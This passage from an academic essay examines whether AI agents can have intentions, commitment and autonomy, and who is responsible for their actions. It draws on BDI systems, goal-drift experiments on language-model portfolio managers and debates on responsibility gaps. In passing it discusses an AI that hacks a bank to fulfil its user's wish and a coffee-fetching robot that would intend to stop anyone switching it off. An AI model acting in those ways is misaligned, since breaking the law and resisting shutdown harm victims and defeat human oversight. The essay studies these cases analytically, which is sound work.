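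The definition is also strict. An agent with a persistent goal of getting Marta to Lisbon would have to keep it even if she called off the trip, as long as she could still get there. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a relativised version, which allows the agent to drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds.

Belief-desire-intention programs put these ideas into practice. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use air traffic to explain why a program would need intentions. If the program recalculates the best landing order whenever the wind changes, conditions may change again before it finishes, but if it never checks its first calculation, it may follow an order that has become impossible. To avoid both problems, it has to store the course of action it has chosen, and Rao and Georgeff call this stored choice its intention. Its beliefs are its stored information about the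 environment, and its desires are its objectives, which may conflict.

Such a program runs in a loop. It generates options from recent events, adds the ones it selects to its store of intentions, and carries out any action that is due. It then takes in new events and deletes intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, much as Cohen and Levesque's definition requires. Designers can choose how firmly the program commits to its intentions. A blindly committed program rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded program lets changes in its beliefs override them, and an open-minded one lets changes in its beliefs or desires override them.

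Rao and Georgeff describe a system of this kind, OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for tasks such as modelling the wind, with up to eighty running at once. The scheduling agent kept to its landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time. A change in the wind did not by itself make it recalculate, although classical decision theory would require it to.

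The Sydney scheduler seems to meet all three folk criteria in a limited way. Its stored choice specifies what the system will do, results from a comparison of alternatives and resists reconsideration. Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, nonetheless argues that "intention" means much less in these programs than in ordinary speech. Anyone who knows a person's plans can predict which objects and events will matter to them, but nothing in a belief-desire-intention framework guarantees this. People also expect an agent with an intention to look for another way when something blocks the first. A robot that cannot open a door, for example, should try another route, ask for help or make a tool, but a program with a fixed library of plans will do so only if someone has written a plan for that case.

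### A flight for 180 euros

Suppose a travel program has booked Marta's seat for 180 euros and can cancel it for a fee of 40. Later an equally good seat goes on sale for less. Because of the fee, switching saves money only if the new seat costs less than 140 euros. If it costs 150, switching would bring the total to 190, so the program has reason to keep the booking whether or not it is committed to it. If it costs 130, the total would be 170. A program that always re-optimises will switch and save 10 euros, while a committed program will keep the booking without reconsidering.

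A policy of leaving bookings alone can be better overall even if the committed program loses 10 euros this time, because checking prices and rebooking take time and other people may have made plans around the original flight. The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Mintoff quotes in *How can intentions make actions rational*, defends human commitment in a similar way. He holds that it can be rational to commit to an action that will not be the best one when the time comes, if one expects to do better with the commitment than without any.

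Keeping the booking when the new price is 130 euros does not prove that a program is committed. It may not have detected the new price, or it may have the wrong figure for the fee. It may also re-optimise constantly but count the disruption of rebooking as a cost of 15 euros. Switching would then cost 130 + 40 + 15 = 185 euros, compared with 180 for keeping the seat. Lowering the price further does not reliably distinguish this program from a committed one. This program will switch once the price falls below 125 euros, but a committed program may also have a rule for reconsidering when it finds an exceptional bargain.

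A better test is to reopen the question for an unrelated reason. Suppose the airline moves the departure by five minutes, which makes no difference to Marta, and asks passengers to confirm, so each program plans the trip again. The committed program had kept the seat only because it wasn't comparing prices, so now it compares them and switches. The program that counts disruption against switching was already comparing prices, so it still keeps the seat.

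| Program | New price 150 | New price 130 | Price still 130, airline asks passengers to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always re-optimises | Keeps | Switches | Has already switched |
| Always re-optimises, counts disruption as 15 euros | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Committed | Keeps | Keeps | Switches |

This test isn't conclusive either. Someone could build a re-optimising program that stops counting disruption as a drawback when the airline asks for confirmation, and it would behave exactly like the committed one. Behaviour can make commitment the simplest explanation, but it can't rule out every alternative. A log of the program's calculations would be better evidence, because we could check whether the program compared the prices at all when the fare fell to 130.

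Whether a program is committed also depends on which goal is in question. The re-optimising program gives up the seat but never stops trying to get Marta to Lisbon. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, it could have a persistent goal of getting her there without having a persistent goal of using any particular seat.

### Intentions inferred from counterfactuals

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that observers can apply without looking inside the agent. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if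 he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal version compares expected utilities. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative policy, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

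and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The full definition fixes each outcome only in the circumstances where the agent intends it, which excludes results that would have happened whatever the agent did. Using a set allows for several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity in order to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would have been enough. She intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because removing it from the set makes no difference.

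Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises its utility under every such intervention and changes its policy only when the change strictly increases that utility.

The test has been applied to agents that learned to play the video game CoinRun. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places adapted, which indicates that it intended to get them.

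Guaranteeing an outcome without changing anything else is harder with language models. A user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee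 an outcome. This problem is likely to be common, because a tester can usually intervene on a chatbot only by adding words.

A more basic question is whether the definition captures intention at all. It concerns outcomes, whereas in ordinary usage people intend their own actions and desire outcomes. By this definition, the darts novice who hits the triple 20 by luck causes the hit intentionally, because he would have had no reason to throw if he could have had the hit without throwing. Most of Malle and Nelson's participants said that he wanted to hit it, but few said that he hit it intentionally, so in this case the definition matches what people say about desire.

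The definition covers only desires that an agent acts on, which is close to what Malle and Nelson would like courts to ask about. Someone who longs for world peace but does nothing about it does not intend it. The definition also covers things that an agent wants only as means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and, if necessary, to stop anyone from switching it off first.

But Ward and colleagues' account leaves out commitment. On this account, the re-optimising program and the committed one both intend to get Marta a seat when they first book at 180 euros, since neither would have paid if she already had one. Ward and colleagues say that they are not analysing intentions for the future. In an appendix, however, they claim to capture commitment, arguing that an agent commits itself to later decisions by choosing a whole policy. This seems wrong, because "switch whenever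 it is cheaper" is also a policy, and an agent that follows it has not settled on any flight.

### Whether language-model agents hold to their goals

A language model has no labelled store of intentions that an engineer could inspect, so researchers have mostly tested whether its behaviour continues to serve a goal someone has given it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards its goal:

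GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. If random choices produced a 15 cm tower, full use of its abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, and the model built a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness would be 0.75. A weak model can have a goal-directedness of 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

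The tasks involved stacking up to five blocks. A model could measure the blocks' heights only imprecisely, but as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues estimated R* from how well each model did on the separate parts of the task. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. They took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. In a separate test, the tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This comes close to testing Cohen and Levesque's condition that agents should be inclined to try again.

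Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made four language models portfolio managers at a fictional firm and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Models with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions also described the assigned goal as the model's "one and only goal".

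In a harder version, the models first had to pursue profit as a means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no more wrong stocks than its baseline in 240 runs, even after profit phases of 64 steps. It drifted only slightly, by failing to sell stocks it already held. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying.

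Arike and colleagues give a reason to doubt that these results measure commitment. A model that faces only pressure can stay on course by repeating what it did in earlier steps, but it has more trouble when the goal requires it to break the pattern. When they replaced a model's earlier replies with random strings, the model drifted more as the number of strings it had seen grew. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, some of the apparent steadfastness is the model imitating its own past behaviour, without having settled on a course in Bratman's sense.

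In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them kept to the profit goal under pressure for 30 steps with almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the takeover came after a long phase on a different goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others correctly identified the assigned goal and invested new money to meet it, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited.

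An agent with a persistent goal should keep it while it is open and drop it once it is achieved, but many of these models had trouble dropping achieved goals. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote a model's standing instructions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. They may have been stubbornly committed to it, or they may not have registered the change, and their trades alone do not show which.

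The results also depend on the setting. When Menon and colleagues asked models to put insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered. The researchers suggest that the task was simpler, or that the models were biased towards one of the goals. The pressure in this experiment was to treat the sickest patients first, so a high drift score doesn't necessarily indicate bad judgement. Both studies of drift also gave the models a choice between only two goals, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the kinds of failure are probably more informative than the scores.

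Looking inside models might help to distinguish commitment from repetition. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, simple programs that try to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped well with intermediate goals but was affected by irrelevant cues that resembled goals. To find a commitment, a probe would have to detect the agent's current goal and also show that the agent had stopped comparing alternatives.

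### Understanding, stakes and sanctions

Some critics would deny that any of this is intention, because the system does not understand what it is doing. A language model can write "I have decided to keep the booking" because people write such sentences, whatever is going on inside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. It discusses the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who point out that the impression of dealing with an agent soon faded with the early chatbot ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not show that the impression is correct and might only make a mistaken impression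 harder to dispel.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them reliably predicts what it does and nothing simpler works as well. They think there is no further fact behind a successful interpretation, so they treat the intentional stance as more than a convenient tool. On this view, whether an artificial agent has intentions is partly an empirical question. An observer who assumed that Qwen3-235B intended to maximise profits would have predicted its trades well until it took over from GPT-4o mini. After that, the observer would have done better to assume that it would continue the pattern.

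Functionalists hold that an intention is any state that plays the role of one, so they care how a system produces its behaviour. For them, the booking in the travel program's memory is an intention if it stops the program from comparing fares, prompts it to arrange a transfer and rules out conflicting trips. Interpretationists and functionalists can agree about the Sydney scheduler, but they disagree about the re-optimising program that imitates commitment perfectly. An interpretationist has little reason to deny that it is committed, whereas a functionalist can point out that it never stopped comparing fares. The functionalist view seems closer to ordinary usage, since Bratman, like Malle and Knobe, takes being committed to mean treating a question as settled.

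Functionalism does not fully answer the objection about understanding. A critic can say that the functional role of an intention includes grasping what a flight is and why someone would want one, and a scheduling program clearly grasps neither. Language models meet this objection better because they can use such information in planning. But their commitments seem to depend heavily on the text they are given. Several models continued another model's course of action after receiving its record, while a person who reads someone else's diary does not normally acquire the writer's intentions.

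A second objection is that the program has no stake in the outcome. If Marta misses her meeting in Lisbon, she loses something and the program does not. Gauthier defends commitment by appealing to how well one's own life goes, and a travel program has no life that could go better or worse. But Bratman argues that agents need intentions because they have limited time and need to coordinate, and Rao and Georgeff argue from the same limits that agents need stored choices, without mentioning anyone's welfare. A human travel agent can also firmly intend to book a flight without caring whether the client enjoys Lisbon. Critics could reply that the travel agent at least cares about keeping the job. That may explain why the travel agent forms the intention, but it does not seem to be part of the intention itself.

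The third objection concerns sanctions. People who announce a plan put their credibility at risk, and Bridewell notes that this social pressure helps others to rely on them. A program that abandons a plan suffers no embarrassment, and a threat of punishment may mean nothing to it. This removes one of the signs that people use to recognise commitment in each other, but commitment can exist without that sign. Someone who resolves to stop smoking and tells nobody has an intention, even though nobody will hold them to it. The absence of sanctions is a stronger objection to blaming a machine than to crediting it with an intention, since blame usually presupposes someone it could affect.

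## Autonomy as freedom from another's control

People usually blame someone for an action only if that person both intended and controlled it. A secretary who types a cruel letter dictated by her employer types it intentionally, but most of the blame seems to belong to the employer. Autonomy therefore matters to responsibility separately from intention. Engineers often call their machines autonomous, but they usually mean something weaker than philosophers do when discussing blame.

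### What the definitions cover

*Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* quotes a common robotics definition from Beer and colleagues, in which autonomy is the extent to which a robot can "carry out its own operations and processes without external control". By this definition, a delivery robot that takes orders at intervals and works unsupervised in between is more autonomous than a teleoperated robot, which a person has to steer throughout its task.

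Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly define the autonomy of AI agents as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At the top, it does everything without oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the system is well aligned and its abilities are tightly limited. They put the ability to generate one's own goals on a separate scale of goal complexity. A system could therefore be fully autonomous on the first scale while pursuing only goals that people gave it.

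By contrast, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003) define autonomy in *Autonomy* as generating one's own goals. They accept that independence from others is a useful practical measure, but hold that an agent does not lose its autonomy by depending on someone for help with a task. To be autonomous, it needs motivations, which are basic preferences that give rise to goals. Greed, one of their examples, does not specify anything to achieve but may produce the goal of robbing a bank. By this standard, the AI in the bank story has little autonomy if it merely adopted Henry Brown's wish for money, even though nobody told it to hack. Carro and Lagnado draw on both definitions, and vary who chooses the means and who sets the goal.

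The word has still more meanings. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers that mentioned autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", and 235 stated or implied a definition. Kim and colleagues classed 178 papers as about how far human operators stay out of a robot's operation, and only three as about the robot's own pursuit of goals. Such ambiguity can make findings look contradictory. One study reported that people trust robots more when the robots are more autonomous, and another reported the opposite. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first measured how little humans intervened, while the second measured the robot's cognitive abilities.

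### One robot, four kinds of control

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. The robot has autonomy over execution if it brakes for trolleys and keeps its balance without a technician at a joystick, even if it has to follow a line painted on the floor. If the hospital removes the line and the robot works out which corridor to take and which ward to visit first, it also has autonomy over means.

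The pharmacy still decides what the robot is for. The robot would gain some autonomy over goals if it learned that one ward tends to run out of insulin on Fridays and took it a supply that nobody had ordered. Even then, it would serve a broader goal that someone gave it, such as keeping the wards stocked. Luck and colleagues treat autonomy over goals as all or nothing, though they say they are ignoring possible degrees of goal generation. The insulin case suggests that such degrees exist.

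The robot might also be able to refuse an order or revise a goal it has accepted. It could decline to deliver a dose that looks dangerous, or abandon a delivery because a patient has collapsed in the corridor. Luck and colleagues regard this ability as a mark of autonomous agents, which adopt other agents' goals only voluntarily. For example, Michael may ask Steve to help him write a paper, and Steve may say no. An autonomous agent can also choose to submit to another's authority, as people do when they defer to an expert.

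A robot can be free from one of these kinds of control but not another. A robot steered by joystick, for example, might still lock its wheels at the top of a staircase. It can then refuse a command even though it has no autonomy over how it carries commands out. If the manufacturer wrote that rule, the robot is resisting the technician but doing exactly what the manufacturer wanted. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes a proposal by Castelfranchi that accounts for this case. He treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from a particular other agent with respect to a particular task.

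The same problem arises with real hospital robots. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* advises stating separately what a robot can do, what its AI can recommend, and how far the work proceeds without human input. It also advises stating who sets the goals, who approves risky actions, who can override the system, and who is accountable for it. A single label such as "highly autonomous" would hide these differences.

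The distinctions also help with a dispute about chatbots. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, calls systems built on foundation models "by no means autonomous". Her diagram shows a model derived from human culture, guardrails that people designed and trained, the user, and a memory of that user. Her claim is mainly about where a system's behaviour comes from, so an engineer can accept it and still say the system works for hours without supervision. It is less convincing as an argument about goals, since a novelist's aims also derive from human culture and we do not usually say that culture controls the novelist.

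### Coerced people and storms

Intention does not require autonomy. A bank cashier with a gun pointed at her may reason that she should hand over the money, form the intention to do so and act on it. She has some control over execution and means, since she moves her own hands and may even choose which drawer to empty. But the robber set the goal and made refusing too dangerous. Most people would excuse her because of the threat, without denying that she acted on purpose. Similarly, a scheduling program could have intentions in the functionalist sense even if its operators set every goal and could overrule it at any moment.

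Freedom from control does not require intention either. A storm has no intentions, though nobody controls it. It has none of the features that List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires of an intentional agent: states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, which is freedom from certain external constraints, and positive freedom, which they describe as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. A storm can have only negative freedom. Luck and colleagues require an autonomous agent to generate its own goals, and anything that does so must have some pro attitudes. Intention and autonomy are therefore fully independent only if autonomy means the absence of outside control, which is roughly what most robotics papers mean by it.

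Even self-government may not be enough to make an agent blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so she could do wrong autonomously and not be to blame for it. The same would be true of a robot that governed itself but did not understand why it should not injure people.

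### Goals that someone else installed

Many arguments against holding robots responsible rest on a capacity that robots lack. Dennett, for example, emphasises beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, and Robert Sparrow emphasises the ability to suffer, without which punishment makes little sense. Engineers can reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) therefore assume for the sake of argument that engineers succeed. They argue that even robots that are conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on their own values might not be responsible, because of how they acquired those values.

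The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now loves her long days in the office. When she reflects on her new values, she endorses them, just as Ann endorses hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the relevant parts of their minds are now the same, autonomy depends partly on a person's history if he is right.

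Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is compelled if its holder cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and did not arrange this herself. Unlike Beth, a robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase, but Mele extends the idea to such cases. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with unshakeable values, and he counts those values as compelled too.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots resemble the devil's creation. A robot needs some objective before it can learn anything, such as maximising a reward function, which scores outcomes. The designers install this objective and the robot cannot shed it, though it may learn many other goals from experience and its conduct may surprise them. Responsibility requires at least some autonomy, so the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in that objective. In 2016 they presented this argument mainly to explain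 why people doubt that robots are moral agents. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) concludes more firmly that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. They add that if this is right, robots cannot share responsibility as members of a human-machine team either.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a far more general conclusion, that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame. He describes four versions of a case in which a man called Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.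 Pereboom argues that Plum does not deserve blame in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is enough to change this. If he is right, robots are in the same position as everyone else in such a world. Hakli and Mäkelä want to exclude robots from responsibility without excusing human beings, so they have to find a relevant difference between programming and an ordinary life.

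### Upbringing and sensitivity to reasons

Hakli and Mäkelä answer the objection that parents also install goals by arguing that autonomy depends on how outside influences shape a person, since everyone's character has outside causes. Their example is a tyrannical soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. He could shed the values his father gave him, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do the same with its basic objective.

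This reply is only partly successful. People also have basic attitudes that they cannot shed, such as an aversion to pain. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that compulsion does not have to come from an agent, so they cannot dismiss these attitudes just because nobody designed them. The mercenary may well have relied on such an attitude, perhaps pity, when he turned against his father's values. If he is still autonomous, a fixed objective need not deprive a robot of autonomy, as long as it is general enough to let the robot revise almost everything else. A delivery robot whose fixed objective is to empty its queue of orders does not have that freedom, but one whose objective is to find out what patients need and help them get it might have a good deal of it. The argument from installed goals therefore seems strong against machines with narrow objectives, but it does not show that every engineered machine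 lacks autonomy.

Another reply is that history doesn't matter, and that an agent is responsible if it responds to reasons in the right way. List assumes three conditions. The agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments, have the information those judgments require, and control which option it takes. None of these conditions concerns how the agent came to be this way. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them, although he thinks there are serious technical obstacles.

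Beth is a problem for this view. After the brainwashing, she still understands right and wrong, knows the relevant facts and controls what she does. If she skips a friend's funeral to finish an article, List's conditions appear to make her fully responsible, even though much of the blame seems to belong to the dean. List says that brainwashed people bear less responsibility, but he counts brainwashing as a lack of information, and Beth's brainwashing changed her values. A defender could say that Beth and the dean share the blame, and that Beth's share grows over the years as she passes up chances to reconsider. That is plausible, but it partly concedes Mele's point because it makes her responsibility depend on her history.

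Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, instead looks at how people actually hold each other responsible. On this view, the practice requires a fairly modest kind of agency, which robots would have if they could follow moral rules. Hakli and Mäkelä would probably object that this leaves open whether the robots deserve to be held responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that people in these debates often talk past each other because they don't state their metaphysical assumptions. The assumption here concerns whether being responsible comes first and justifies the practice, or whether the practice determines who counts as responsible, and studying robots does not answer that question.

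### The responsibility gap

As machines gain autonomy, their makers and users lose control over what the machines do. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that these people then lose responsibility too. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts, could freely decide what to do and had suitable alternatives.

This works well with ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users have control over a product because they know from its instructions, which may be unwritten, what it will do in normal use. Sometimes nobody has enough control. For example, a vehicle on Mars might fall into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible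 in this case and society bears the cost.

He then supposes that the Mars vehicle steers itself, having learned from video images which ground is easy to cross, and that it again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had been changing its own settings since it was installed.

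Matthias thinks such failures are unavoidable. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned the way they can read the rules in an older expert system. With genetic programming, the computer even writes the program. Programmers go from writing every line to creating what Matthias calls "software organisms". He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

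Sparrow applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. In a 2007 article that List quotes, he says that the more autonomous these weapons become, the less we can properly hold their designers, or the officers who order their use, responsible for what they do. In Sparrow's view, we cannot hold the weapon responsible either, because we cannot punish it, and blaming the officer would sometimes mean blaming him for actions he had no control over. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, whereas Sparrow concludes that using such weapons in war is unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer.

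The gap arises because human blame and machine blame depend on different things. A maker is less to blame when she has less control, but the machine does not become more to blame as a result. It would have to be the right kind of agent, and choosing its own means does not give it moral judgment. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more when it chose the means itself, but that shows only how people attribute blame. List adapts a more precise definition from Johannes Himmelreich, in which a gap exists when an agent too simple to be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done it would have been. A storm that floods a town leaves no gap under this definition, because no agent caused the flood.

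### People who knowingly run a risk

Leveringhaus argues that users who knowingly take risks remain responsible, and his argument can be extended to makers. Matthias's argument depends heavily on the claim that makers cannot predict what a particular machine will do on a particular occasion. But a drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, or whom, and that does not excuse him. Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics about how often lifts perform well are no guarantee against error, and therefore do not help to assign responsibility. This seems wrong, since people are often to blame for harm that they knew about only as a probability. List also denies that unpredictability alone absolves makers and operators.

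Matthias partly concedes the point, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this a different matter from responsibility for the particular failure. The distinction is real, but it may not excuse the manufacturer much. In another of his cases, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the galloping, but a company that lets a robot try out new ways of moving in homes with children could foresee that it might hit a child, and should have limited its speed.

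The reply works less well when people have taken reasonable care. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A patient who receives a false alarm may suffer a good deal, but it is hard to say that anyone acted wrongly. In such a case, the lack of anyone to blame need not be a problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem.

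The bank hack is a harder case because a person who did the same thing would be a thief. If Brown's developer knew that the system sometimes broke the law to reach its goals and released it anyway, the developer was reckless, which is serious but is a different wrong from robbing a bank. If the developer tested the system carefully and found nothing, even the charge of recklessness fails. A developer's knowledge of a risk therefore closes many gaps in responsibility, but some only partly.

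Manipulation arguments also make it harder to excuse a machine's makers. Nobody who hears about Beth thinks the dean is innocent because Beth now acts on her own values. Designers who install objectives that a machine cannot shed have a kind of influence over it that parents never have over their children. Hakli and Mäkelä's case for excusing robots is therefore also a reason to look closely at the people who chose the objectives. It does not make those people responsible for everything the machine does, because choosing an objective is different from choosing each action the machine learns to take to pursue it.

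### The comparison with corporations

List proposes closing the gap differently, by holding some machines themselves responsible. He starts from the fact that people already do this with organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. Following Philip Pettit, List argues that the company itself should have been held responsible.

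List then argues that an AI system, like an organisation, can be an agent distinct from the people behind it. Those people are responsible to the extent that they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it, but their combined responsibility may be less than a human wrongdoer would have borne. He compares a system's designers to an adult's parents, who helped to make him what he is but are normally not responsible for what he does. Hakli and Mäkelä would reject this comparison, because they think engineering an agent's values is much closer to brainwashing than to bringing up a child.

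For List, an entity must meet three conditions to be responsible. He does not argue that machines must be responsible because a gap would otherwise remain. A hurricane is not responsible for the damage it causes, even when no human is to blame. Many companies plausibly meet the conditions, because their compliance departments and ethics committees can judge a plan wrong and stop it. Outsiders can also challenge a company's decision with moral reasons and get an answer, which makes the company what Pettit calls "conversable".

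The comparison with companies is weakest here. A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because it contains people who can, whereas an AI system contains no people. List answers that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the organisation or system as a whole responds to reasons. That is fair in principle, but it means the corporate case does little to show that machines can meet this condition. Language models can discuss moral objections fluently, which makes them conversable in a superficial sense. But List also requires an agent to respond appropriately to its own moral judgments, and a good answer in conversation is weak evidence that it does.

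Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite lesson from the same comparison. They argue that a group's members choose its purpose and how it makes decisions, and that it can act only through them, so it would be unfair to hold the group itself responsible. They admit that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control once running. If only control over execution mattered, a robot would be a better candidate for responsibility than a company, but they argue against holding robots responsible because of where the robots' goals came from.

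For high-stakes uses, List proposes that regulators permit an autonomous system only if the system, or a legal representative who assumes its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. Regulators might also require assets or insurance to pay for any harm, so that companies cannot escape liability by delegating risky decisions to an algorithm. Where a responsible machine is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for damage even if they did nothing wrong. This would compensate Brown's victims without anyone having to decide whether the AI deserved blame.

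## How people explain what robots and chatbots do

People explain what machines do even when it harms nobody, which is most of the time. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may say that it is heading for the kitchen because it wants to recharge. The chairman experiment suggests that disapproval may change how people use words like "intentionally", so explanations of harmless actions should show more clearly how people understand the machine.

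### A person and a robot in the same kitchen

To compare judgments of people and robots, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students in Sweden eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Each picture had a one-line caption. Ellis was a woman in the pictures shown to 47 students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. In four pictures Ellis mopped the floor, made a fantastic cake, got a tip from the dinner guests and was happy to be in the kitchen. In the other four Ellis lied about having cooked the dinner, burnt a cake, broke a glass and was frustrated over cooking. The students rated on seven-point scales how intentional each behaviour was, how much control Ellis had over it and how desirable it was.

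On average, students rated the woman (4.14) and the robot (4.16) almost the same for intentionality. They thought the robot had slightly less control (4.08 against 4.61), and the gap was especially large for lying and being happy.

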